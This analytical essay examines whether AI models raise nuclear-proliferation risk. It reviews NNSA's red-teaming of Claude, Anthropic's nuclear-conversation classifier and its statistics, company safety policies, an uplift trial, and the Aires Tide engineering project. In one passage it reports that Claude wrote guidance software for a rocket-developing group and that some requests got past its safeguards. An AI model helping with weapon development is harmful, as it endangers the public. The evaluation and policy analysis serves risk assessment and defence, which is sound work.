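NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads, can compare a model's answers with classified information. In April 2024 it began assessing whether Anthropic's Claude models could contribute to nuclear proliferation. NNSA staff spent a year "red teaming" the models (deliberately trying to draw out harmful answers) in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership's wider aim as finding ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings.

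This is probably the best-informed nuclear assessment of a commercial model that has been publicly acknowledged, but it is also one of the least useful to outsiders, because Anthropic's August 2025 description of the work didn't estimate how much its models could help a weapon programme or say where they had done well or badly. NNSA evidently considered the risk worth trying to control, but a reader can't tell whether its staff had found a serious danger or were taking precautions against a future one.

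More recent government testing is also hard to follow from outside. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished the testing framework by the beginning of August but have kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part, so outsiders don't know whether the reviews cover nuclear weapons.

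### NNSA and Anthropic's classifier

NNSA's testing led to one tool whose results Anthropic has published, a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025 and compares it to an email spam filter. The classifier is meant to let students, engineers and doctors ask about reactors or nuclear medicine while catching people who seem to be working on a weapon.

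NNSA first listed signs that a conversation might concern weapon development, keeping the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it and build the classifier from it. Because NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts that it generated from NNSA's samples. There were more than 300 of these, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the labels it expected, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

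The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall it labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly, which the press reported as "96 per cent accuracy".

Those three figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were worrying. The share among real users must be tiny, so false alarms matter much more than they did in the test. Suppose that 100,000 people ask about nuclear subjects and ten of them want a weapon. A classifier that caught nine or ten of those ten, but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations, would also flag about 1,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

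The lack of false alarms in the test does not rule this out. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would have roughly a 45 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts. The test shows that the classifier is not severely oversensitive, but it was much too small to show how the classifier would perform on millions of conversations.

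Anthropic had already begun using the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, and reported that real conversations were more complex than the artificial ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some Anthropic testers who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running. This result is encouraging, but it shows only that the classifier can catch people who ask fairly openly. Anthropic published no figure for how often it catches people who try to hide what they want.

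The accuracy figure measures how often the classifier agreed with labels that NNSA had approved, on prompts that Anthropic had modelled on NNSA's examples. It does not measure whether Claude's answers to the worrying prompts would have been correct, or whether a correct answer would have brought anyone closer to a weapon. A classifier could be perfectly accurate even if the model could provide nothing dangerous. However accurate it is on Claude, it also does nothing about a rival's model. VCDNP stresses that anyone can easily disable the safeguards on a model whose weights are public, and concludes that those who protect nuclear sites will have to carry most of the burden.

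### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, the nuclear safety specialist mentioned earlier, doubts that the classifier protects anything, arguing that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there is nothing for the classifier to stop. Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry. The institute reports that she regards Anthropic's promise as both a magic trick and "security theater".

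Her argument applies to the assessment as well as to the classifier. If NNSA's staff asked Claude for secrets it had never encountered, they would have learned very little from its failure to supply them. The company could then present that failure as evidence of safety and the classifier as extra protection, even though neither Claude's safety nor the classifier would have been properly tested.

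Anthropic had given its reasons for the work before Khlaaf made this criticism. It argued that reactors and weapons involve the same physics, and that developers should watch closely for dangerous technical knowledge as models become more capable. The company was partly preparing for models it had not yet built. That is a fair reason to develop a classifier early, but it doesn't show whether the present one has prevented any harm.

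Khlaaf is surely right that a model can't repeat a secret document it has never read. Her argument is weaker if she means that only secrets in the training text matter, since a capable model might infer from public sources something that the government considers secret, as the Livermore physicists did. NNSA's staff are among the few people who would recognise this, so they have good reason to test even a model trained without secrets.

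Her position could be restated to survive this reply. If a piece of information is secret, the model probably lacks it, and if it is public, the user could have found it without the model, so the uplift looks small either way. But this argument works only if finding, checking and combining public information takes the user little effort, and at Livermore it took three people with doctorates almost three years. The main point in dispute is whether a model removes much of that work, and the only measurement of this in the published nuclear assessments is the hours that OpenAI's testers saved in 2023.

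Khlaaf's reasoning also suggests another safeguard. If a model's danger depends on its training text, developers could reduce it by removing the most sensitive material before training. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a possible measure but considers its effectiveness an open question. In nuclear physics, removing enough text to make a model safer might also make it worse at helping with reactors and medicine.

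### How safety policies and laws treat nuclear risk

Most leading AI companies have a written policy that sets thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company promises stronger protections. Laws and official codes increasingly require such policies. The policies all refer to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in some form, or once did, but they differ in how they treat nuclear weapons.

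| Policy or law | Treatment of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's frameworks | A subject for research, with no threshold of its own |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Thresholds covered all four weapon types until 2026, and now cover chemical and biological weapons only |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | One threshold for uplift with any of the four |
| European Union's code of practice | CBRN is one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess |
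| California's frontier AI law | Expert-level help with making or releasing any of the four can count as a catastrophic risk |

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, released as a trial in 2023, tracked nuclear risk in one category with chemical, biological and radiological risks, and graded the danger from low to critical. In April 2025, OpenAI moved "Nuclear and Radiological" to a new list of research categories, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines as areas that could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy.

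A nuclear explosion would be severe and irreversible. If nuclear risk doesn't meet OpenAI's criteria, the company must doubt that a model could contribute to an explosion, doubt that a model adds much to existing sources, or be unable to measure the contribution. Either doubt would be a reason to think the risk is low, but being unable to measure the contribution would only mean that the company doesn't know how high the risk is.

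OpenAI gives both kinds of reason in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that it wrote to satisfy California's law and the European code. It points to physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material and specialised equipment. It also argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapon development outside a classified setting. The company says it will keep developing its account of the threat and consult national security officials on how to assess it.

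The same document sorts CBRN abilities into three tiers. At the lowest, a model offers little more than a search engine does, or gives experts minor help. A model reaches the second tier if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known chemical or biological threat. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in common use, so that the baseline doesn't shift. The third tier covers new threats on the scale of the most dangerous biological agents, and systems that could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat on their own.

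Neither of the upper tiers describes a nuclear ability. OpenAI's definition of CBRN risk covers nuclear weapons, so a model that gave a state's engineers substantial help with them would fall within it, but the company would have to decide how to respond without a tier written for that case.

Anthropic came closer to describing such a case in its earlier policy. According to its history of the policy, in March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the CBRN programmes of states with moderate resources. This threshold suited nuclear weapons well, because a state with engineers but little experience probably has more to gain from a model than a lone novice does.

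Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its thresholds now refer only to chemical and biological weapons. In early February, the table of contents in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for risks from all four weapon types. By May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 listed chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear ones, among the areas the company had assessed under its policy.

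Anthropic has not explained the change in its announcement of the new policy or its list of later revisions. The announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), describes the company's existing protections as mainly a response to chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources. Such people have almost no prospect of getting fissile material, so a company that worries chiefly about them has little reason to set a nuclear threshold. Anthropic may also have preferred to leave nuclear testing to NNSA, which knows the correct answers. Both explanations are guesses, and the change does not necessarily mean that Anthropic has stopped its nuclear work.

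The newest cards also show how a company can avoid estimating uplift by comparing a new model with its own earlier one. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not, overall, go beyond the company's most capable model. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise described that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. This is a reasonable way to save effort when models appear every few weeks. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the earlier assessment, and the public has not seen one for nuclear weapons.

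Google DeepMind's single threshold covers nuclear weapons, but it has the measurement problem described earlier for CBRN as a category. The European code has a similar limitation. It requires developers to assess CBRN risk but lets them define their own tiers, so OpenAI can comply with tiers that, above the lowest level, describe only chemical and biological threats.

California's law is unusual because it includes a baseline. A developer does not have to treat a model's output as a catastrophic risk if the same information is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This makes Khlaaf's dispute a legal question too. If a model assembles a weapon concept from forty published papers, each fact is public, but the assembled account may not be. A lawyer could argue that forty papers are not "substantially similar" to one clear explanation, and the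 US government made a similar argument in 1979 about Howard Morland's magazine article. No court has yet decided how the exemption applies to a nuclear case.

### What a biological trial can and cannot tell us

In biology, researchers can run something close to the ideal experiment because the tasks are ordinary laboratory work, a trial can use harmless materials, and hundreds of people can take part at reasonable cost. Hong and colleagues published such a trial in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a set of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus, and recorded how far each person got. Some could use language models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet.

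Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The trial therefore found no sign that models helped novices to complete the sequence, though a difference of one person is too small to suggest that models hindered them. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 6 in favour of the model group.

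A finer analysis, however, gave weak evidence that the models helped. The researchers pooled the individual tasks and estimated that a model multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The lower end would mean that the models reduced novices' chance of success, and the upper end would be a large improvement.

This uncertainty grows when a project has several steps. If three steps were independent and the same multiplier applied to each, an uplift of 1.4 per step would become about 2.7 overall. The overall uplift would be 0.4 at the low end of the range and 18 at the high end. A trial that is quite informative about one task can therefore leave the risk of the whole project almost unknown.

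Anthropic, which supported the trial, calls the results ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the biological tests that it can run quickly, so the company no longer thinks it can argue strongly that the risk is low, but it doesn't think the tests show that the risk is high either. Practical trials would be better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The 2026 trial has this problem, since current models may do better than those of mid-2025.

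The figures do not transfer to nuclear weapons. The novices had a laboratory, equipment and materials, so they were roughly in the position of a nuclear programme that has already met its most expensive requirement. They worked for weeks, whereas a state's engineers would have years to learn from a model's advice and their own mistakes. A 1.4-fold improvement in laboratory tasks is no reason to expect the same in metallurgy or running an industrial plant.

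The trial does support the earlier caution about written tests. In mid-2025, models could already answer many difficult biology questions, yet few of the novices who used them completed the sequence. A model's high score on nuclear engineering questions would likewise be weak evidence that a novice using it could do any of the engineering.

The trial's reassuring result can't be extended to states, which can employ trained people. They may gain more from a model than the novices did, because they can recognise a bad suggestion, ask a better question and try the answer on equipment they already understand. They also know more to begin with, so they may need less help. The trial can't show which effect is stronger because it did not include trained people.

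Researchers could fill part of this gap without using classified information. They could give trained engineers a difficult industrial task unrelated to weapons, let half of them use a current language model, and measure how long each group took to produce parts that met the specification. The Frontier Model Forum has named evaluation methods that need no classified information as a subject for future work, though it was referring to the security of nuclear sites. A trial with engineers would measure how much a model speeds up one kind of practical work for one kind of actor. Someone with a security clearance would still have to judge how closely that work resembles building a nuclear weapon.

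## Whether AI systems could supply more than information

A trial with engineers would measure how much a language model helps as an adviser, but many current systems do more than advise. AI companies now sell agents, which can carry out a series of steps on a computer with little supervision, such as writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. An estimate of uplift that counts only the information an agent provides may be too low.

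### The argument for low uplift

People who expect AI to add little to the nuclear danger usually reason along these lines:

1. Language models supply mainly information.
2. Lack of information is not the bottleneck for an actor that wants a nuclear weapon.
3. Language models do not loosen whatever the bottleneck is.
4. The absolute uplift from language models is therefore small.

The evidence that fissile material is the bottleneck supports the claim about information, at least for novices and small groups. The support is weaker for a state that plans to make its own material and has engineering problems to solve.

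The conclusion that language models add little to nuclear capability could hold even if they supplied much more than information. A group with no fissile material would gain almost nothing from flawless engineering software. But the usual reason for thinking that models can't make fissile material easier to obtain is that they supply mainly information, and enriching uranium takes more than information. If models don't supply mainly information, the argument needs another reason.

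Language models now supply more than information. They do a growing share of the work that people do entirely on a computer, such as programming, simulation and paperwork. Computer crime can consist almost entirely of such work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people the company caught misusing its Claude models, concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon entirely on a computer, so the same systems would remove a much smaller part of the work. How much that helps depends on which tasks are holding a particular actor back.

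### Advice during practical work

An apprentice learns by doing a task badly, asking why it went wrong and trying again. A language model can answer questions at any hour, and many models can examine a photograph of the apprentice's work. If much of an experienced colleague's help is conversation, a model might replace some of it.

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished the ability to practise a craft from "interactional expertise", the ability to talk about it as competently as its practitioners do. Collins had spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing their work. In one test, he and a physicist from the field answered the same technical questions, and nine other specialists tried to tell them apart. Seven couldn't decide, and two took Collins for the physicist.

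A model's fluent answers are therefore no evidence that it could do the work it describes, and a user who learns to talk the same way may still be unable to do it. But being able to talk competently about the work is useful in itself, because it helps someone spot a weak proposal or manage people whose jobs they could not do. Anthropic describes a user, apparently linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer, who had Claude play a hostile expert reviewer of a proposal for an anti-torpedo system and used the criticism to improve each draft. New nuclear weapon designers likewise spent much of their training having senior colleagues criticise their proposals. Nobody knows, though, whether Claude's criticism would have improved the anti-torpedo system as well as the proposal.

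A model is probably a poorer critic of nuclear weapon work than of ordinary engineering. Collins and Evans thought that people acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners, and that someone who only reads the papers can't tell which ones specialists take seriously. Programmers and amateur machinists have many of those conversations in public, but weapon designers had most of theirs in secret.

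Even good advice may not be enough to teach a practical skill. Collins's laser builders failed to learn from people who knew all the details but had never built a laser. That finding may not apply to language models, which could have learned from the accounts of hundreds of builders. Hong and colleagues tested whether a model's help improved laboratory work in biology, but the result was too uncertain to show whether it made a difference. A model seems most likely to shorten training in ordinary crafts such as machining, which would help a state or an organised group with a workshop more than a novice without one.

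### Skill built into equipment

People can also do without a skill if somebody builds it into a machine. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, is the standard example. In the mid-1980s researchers moved tubes by hand between baths at different temperatures and added fresh enzyme in every round because the heat destroyed it. A heat-resistant enzyme and a programmable heating block removed most of that work. Manufacturers later sold ready-mixed ingredients, and students now do PCR at school.

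If machines could do the skilled work of building a nuclear weapon, tacit knowledge would be less of an obstacle. Allison and Herzog expect AI and 3D printing together to make some of the necessary parts easier to produce. They argue that this could happen without anyone intending to help weapon programmes, because companies improve general-purpose models and machines for ordinary customers.

PCR was unusually well suited to this treatment. Thousands of laboratories wanted it, and researchers could tell within hours whether a reaction had worked, so manufacturers had the money and feedback to perfect the equipment. There is also a large market for machines that shape metal, but not for equipment that only weapon builders need.

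Montgomery doubts that 3D printing will help newcomers much even with general manufacturing. Printing precise parts takes considerable tacit knowledge of its own, and engineers know less about how printed parts behave than how machined parts do. He reports no evidence so far that the technology has increased the risk of weapons of mass destruction spreading. He expects it to help states that already have nuclear weapons more than states that want them.

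### Agents that do engineering work

An AI agent can now deliver a finished program instead of explaining how to write one. Two cases that became public in 2026 give some idea of how useful this is to very different users.

Anthropic's report describes a group in northern Yemen that was developing a guided rocket, a long-range ballistic missile and other missile designs. The group used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

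The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since the group returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The company banned the group's accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

Schneier (2026), in *Using AI for Weapons Development*, a post on his computer security blog, expects more such cases because AI systems "democratize expertise and capability". He is partly right. Claude seems to have done the work of several programmers, whom the rocket team might have struggled to hire. But Anthropic says the users in its weapon development cases already had relevant expertise and access to the hardware, so these cases don't show that Claude could enable a novice to build a rocket.

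We can't tell from this case how large the uplift was. Nobody outside the group knows whether the software or the rocket was at fault, or how hired programmers would have performed. Anthropic saw only part of the programme, and the group was not using the company's most capable class of models. Guidance software also helps with only one requirement for a nuclear weapon, its delivery. Even if early tests fail, an agent that helps a team diagnose the failures could still shorten the time between tests.

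NNSA's Aires Tide project used AI for engineering in a country that already has nuclear weapons. In June, NNSA (2026) announced that its laboratories had used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to produce a test vehicle. The vehicle carries instruments to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would be exposed to on the way to its target. It is not a weapon and contains no nuclear explosive.

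Brandon Williams, the NNSA administrator, describes the design work in War on the Rocks. Engineers gave their requirements to a commercial AI model running on classified computers with no outside connection, and it produced thousands of initial options. A supercomputer simulated these to narrow them down. The engineers and the model then refined the design in repeated rounds, and the engineers made the final selection and checked it against the requirements. SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, based on an interview with two of the project's leaders, adds that the AI could run simulations, compare the results and present options, sparing engineers the slow work of setting up each run by hand.

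According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, the team designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, which normally takes about two years. That is roughly a fivefold speedup. NNSA claims a sevenfold speedup at a fifteenth of the cost. These are the builders' own figures, and they don't separate the contribution of AI from that of 3D printing. They also seem to leave out the time an industry team spent getting the AI model to run at Los Alamos, which was most of a year. The May flight tests used smaller versions of the vehicles dropped from a balloon, a much gentler test than a missile flight.

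Williams thinks AI and 3D printing can overcome two long-standing constraints on advanced weapons, scarce engineering talent and high production costs. If any country could use them this way, a shortage of engineers would matter much less. But Williams also writes that not just anyone could get a useful design from an AI model, and the details of the project support him. The laboratories already had good simulation software, data on earlier vehicles and engineers who could recognise a bad answer. SIGNAL Media reports that industry partners could not even print the vehicle's body at the scale and speed required.

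Aires Tide is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up engineering for an organisation that is already very capable. It is weak evidence about the nuclear part of a weapon, which the project did not involve, and about what a newcomer could do. A state with a civil nuclear industry falls between a newcomer and a very capable organisation, because it would have engineers to check the results but not decades of weapon data to check them against.

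### AI and the security of nuclear material

The argument for low uplift would be weakest if AI made fissile material easier to steal, because getting that material is the bottleneck. Experts who took part in the Frontier Model Forum's workshops thought AI could in theory help malicious actors gather information, plan and deceive staff. None of these abilities is specific to nuclear sites, and the Forum calls the findings preliminary. Part of the concern is that civil nuclear operators have long shared information about safety and operations with the public. This may have posed less risk when people had to request documents and piece the information together by hand. A language model can do that work much faster, as it can with published design information.

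A thief with a better plan would still have to get past guards and barriers. Operators can also reconsider what they publish. The Forum is unsure which further measures are needed, and whether the AI industry or the nuclear industry is better placed to take them.

Defenders can use AI too. Allison and Herzog report that the International Atomic Energy Agency is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections. Montgomery is more cautious about how much AI will help defenders, because some computer analyses of news articles, meant to detect weapon programmes, missed known ones.

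There is almost no public evidence on how much AI would help someone steal nuclear material, and publishing a detailed test could help thieves.

### Allison and Herzog's model

Instead of stealing nuclear material, a state can make its own, but it has to hide the work. In September 2025, Allison and Herzog published a formal model in the journal *Risk Analysis* of whether AI will make that work easier to hide.

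The model calculates the chance of detecting a secret nuclear weapons programme from the gap between two scores. The concealment score represents technology that helps a state pursue a bomb unnoticed, including AI and 3D printing. It starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The detection score represents technology that helps others notice, such as satellites and sensors. It starts at 50 and rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. The chance of detection is about 50 per cent when the scores are equal and never falls below 10 per cent.

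The main result is the number of attempts that escape detection over ten years:

Expected undetected attempts = attempts per year × probability that an attempt goes undetected, added up over ten years

Allison and Herzog set the first term at 0.05 attempts a year. They reason that about ten technically advanced states without nuclear weapons each have a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret programme each year.

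The six scenarios combine three speeds of AI progress with two paths for detection. If no ceiling slowed it, concealment would double about every three years with "Limited AI", every two years with "Disruptive AI" and every seven months with "Transformative AI". Detection gains either 9 points in two ordinary steps or 32 points in three large upgrades (the "moonshot"). A second run of all six scenarios adds the assumption that up to four times as many attempts will occur once concealment is far ahead of detection.

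| AI progress | Ordinary detection | Large upgrades | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Large upgrades, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 0.17 undetected attempts in the decade means a 16 per cent chance of at least one, while an expected 1.44 means a 76 per cent chance.

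With ordinary detection and a fixed attempt rate, an attempt has close to a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection once concealment leads by more than a few points. Each year in the lead therefore adds about 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, to the total. Concealment leads for about 3.7 years of the decade with limited AI, 5.6 with disruptive AI and 8.9 with transformative AI. Even if it led from the first day, the total would be only 0.45, and faster AI progress could not raise it further unless more states tried.

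The most alarming figure, 1.44, therefore depends on the assumption that AI will lead more states to seek a bomb. That may well happen, but Allison and Herzog acknowledge that they chose these settings because they seemed plausible, not because they had a precedent. The figure deserves little weight if governments decide whether to seek a bomb mostly for political reasons.

The most reassuring figure depends on ending the comparison after ten years. With limited AI and the large upgrades, concealment reaches about 80 points by then and detection 82. Under the article's formulas, concealment would overtake detection about four months later if governments did nothing more. The upgrades delay that point by about four years in total, but by only four months with transformative AI. Allison and Herzog therefore conclude that detection would not be enough and that governments would also need to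 control the technology or give states less reason to want a bomb.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the article. Allison and Herzog say they chose one setting to match the international inspectors' goal of a 90 per cent chance of detection, but at the starting scores their formula gives more than 99.99 per cent. Safeguards have never been that good, as Iraq showed. They also claim that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their formula gives a cut of about 6 per cent. One printed equation has a reversed sign, which would make programmes easier to find as concealment improved, though the published results match the correct version. Allison and Herzog used OpenAI's o3 model to help check the derivations.

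A larger problem is that Allison and Herzog offer no evidence that a state's ability to hide a nuclear plant will improve at the speeds they use. They took those speeds from trends in 3D printing and similar tools, the growth of computer chips, the time between two OpenAI models and a rule of thumb about AI progress. AI also can't hide every sign of a plant. Montgomery points out that a building full of 3D-printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges.

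The results also count undetected attempts rather than finished weapons, so a badly run programme that nobody noticed would count the same as a successful one. The model represents limits on material only through the ceiling of 120, which Allison and Herzog call a stylised stand-in. It can help show which assumptions would make AI dangerous, but it can't estimate how much AI would help a state build a bomb.

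### Evidence that AI can compress tacit knowledge

Allison and Herzog's case for concern also rests on a claim about skill. They write that, in the worst case, advanced AI systems may rival entire weapon design teams within a few years, "especially in compressing tacit knowledge". They do not define "compressing", which could mean that a model contains the knowledge, can teach it to people, or can do the work so that nobody needs to learn it.

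They cite *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), in which the philosopher Céline Budding argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge. However, she uses the term in a different sense, which she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. In a talk on the same subject, *Investigating LLMs internal processing through tacit knowledge*, she explains that it means rules or structures that a system represents implicitly and that affect its behaviour. For example, a model that reliably matches verbs to their subjects might contain such a rule even though nobody programmed it in.

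Her argument concerns what happens inside a language model. It does not show that a model can teach a person to machine metal or judge a test result, or that a model has learned a weapons laboratory's standards from public text. She calls the evidence preliminary in the talk. *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an article on her university's news site, Cursor, reports that she regards this kind of tacit knowledge as limited.

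Allison and Herzog also suggest that models may guide less experienced staff through the steps of making a weapon, and cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. But OpenAI's testers measured only the time saved on research.

Aires Tide is later and better evidence, but it supports a narrower claim. The AI system ran the simulations, so the engineers did not have to pass on their skill in setting them up. A weapon programme might likewise need fewer staff for work done entirely on a computer. No comparable evidence shows that AI can replace the practised skill of people who handle material and make parts, or the judgement of people who decide whether a finished weapon can be trusted.
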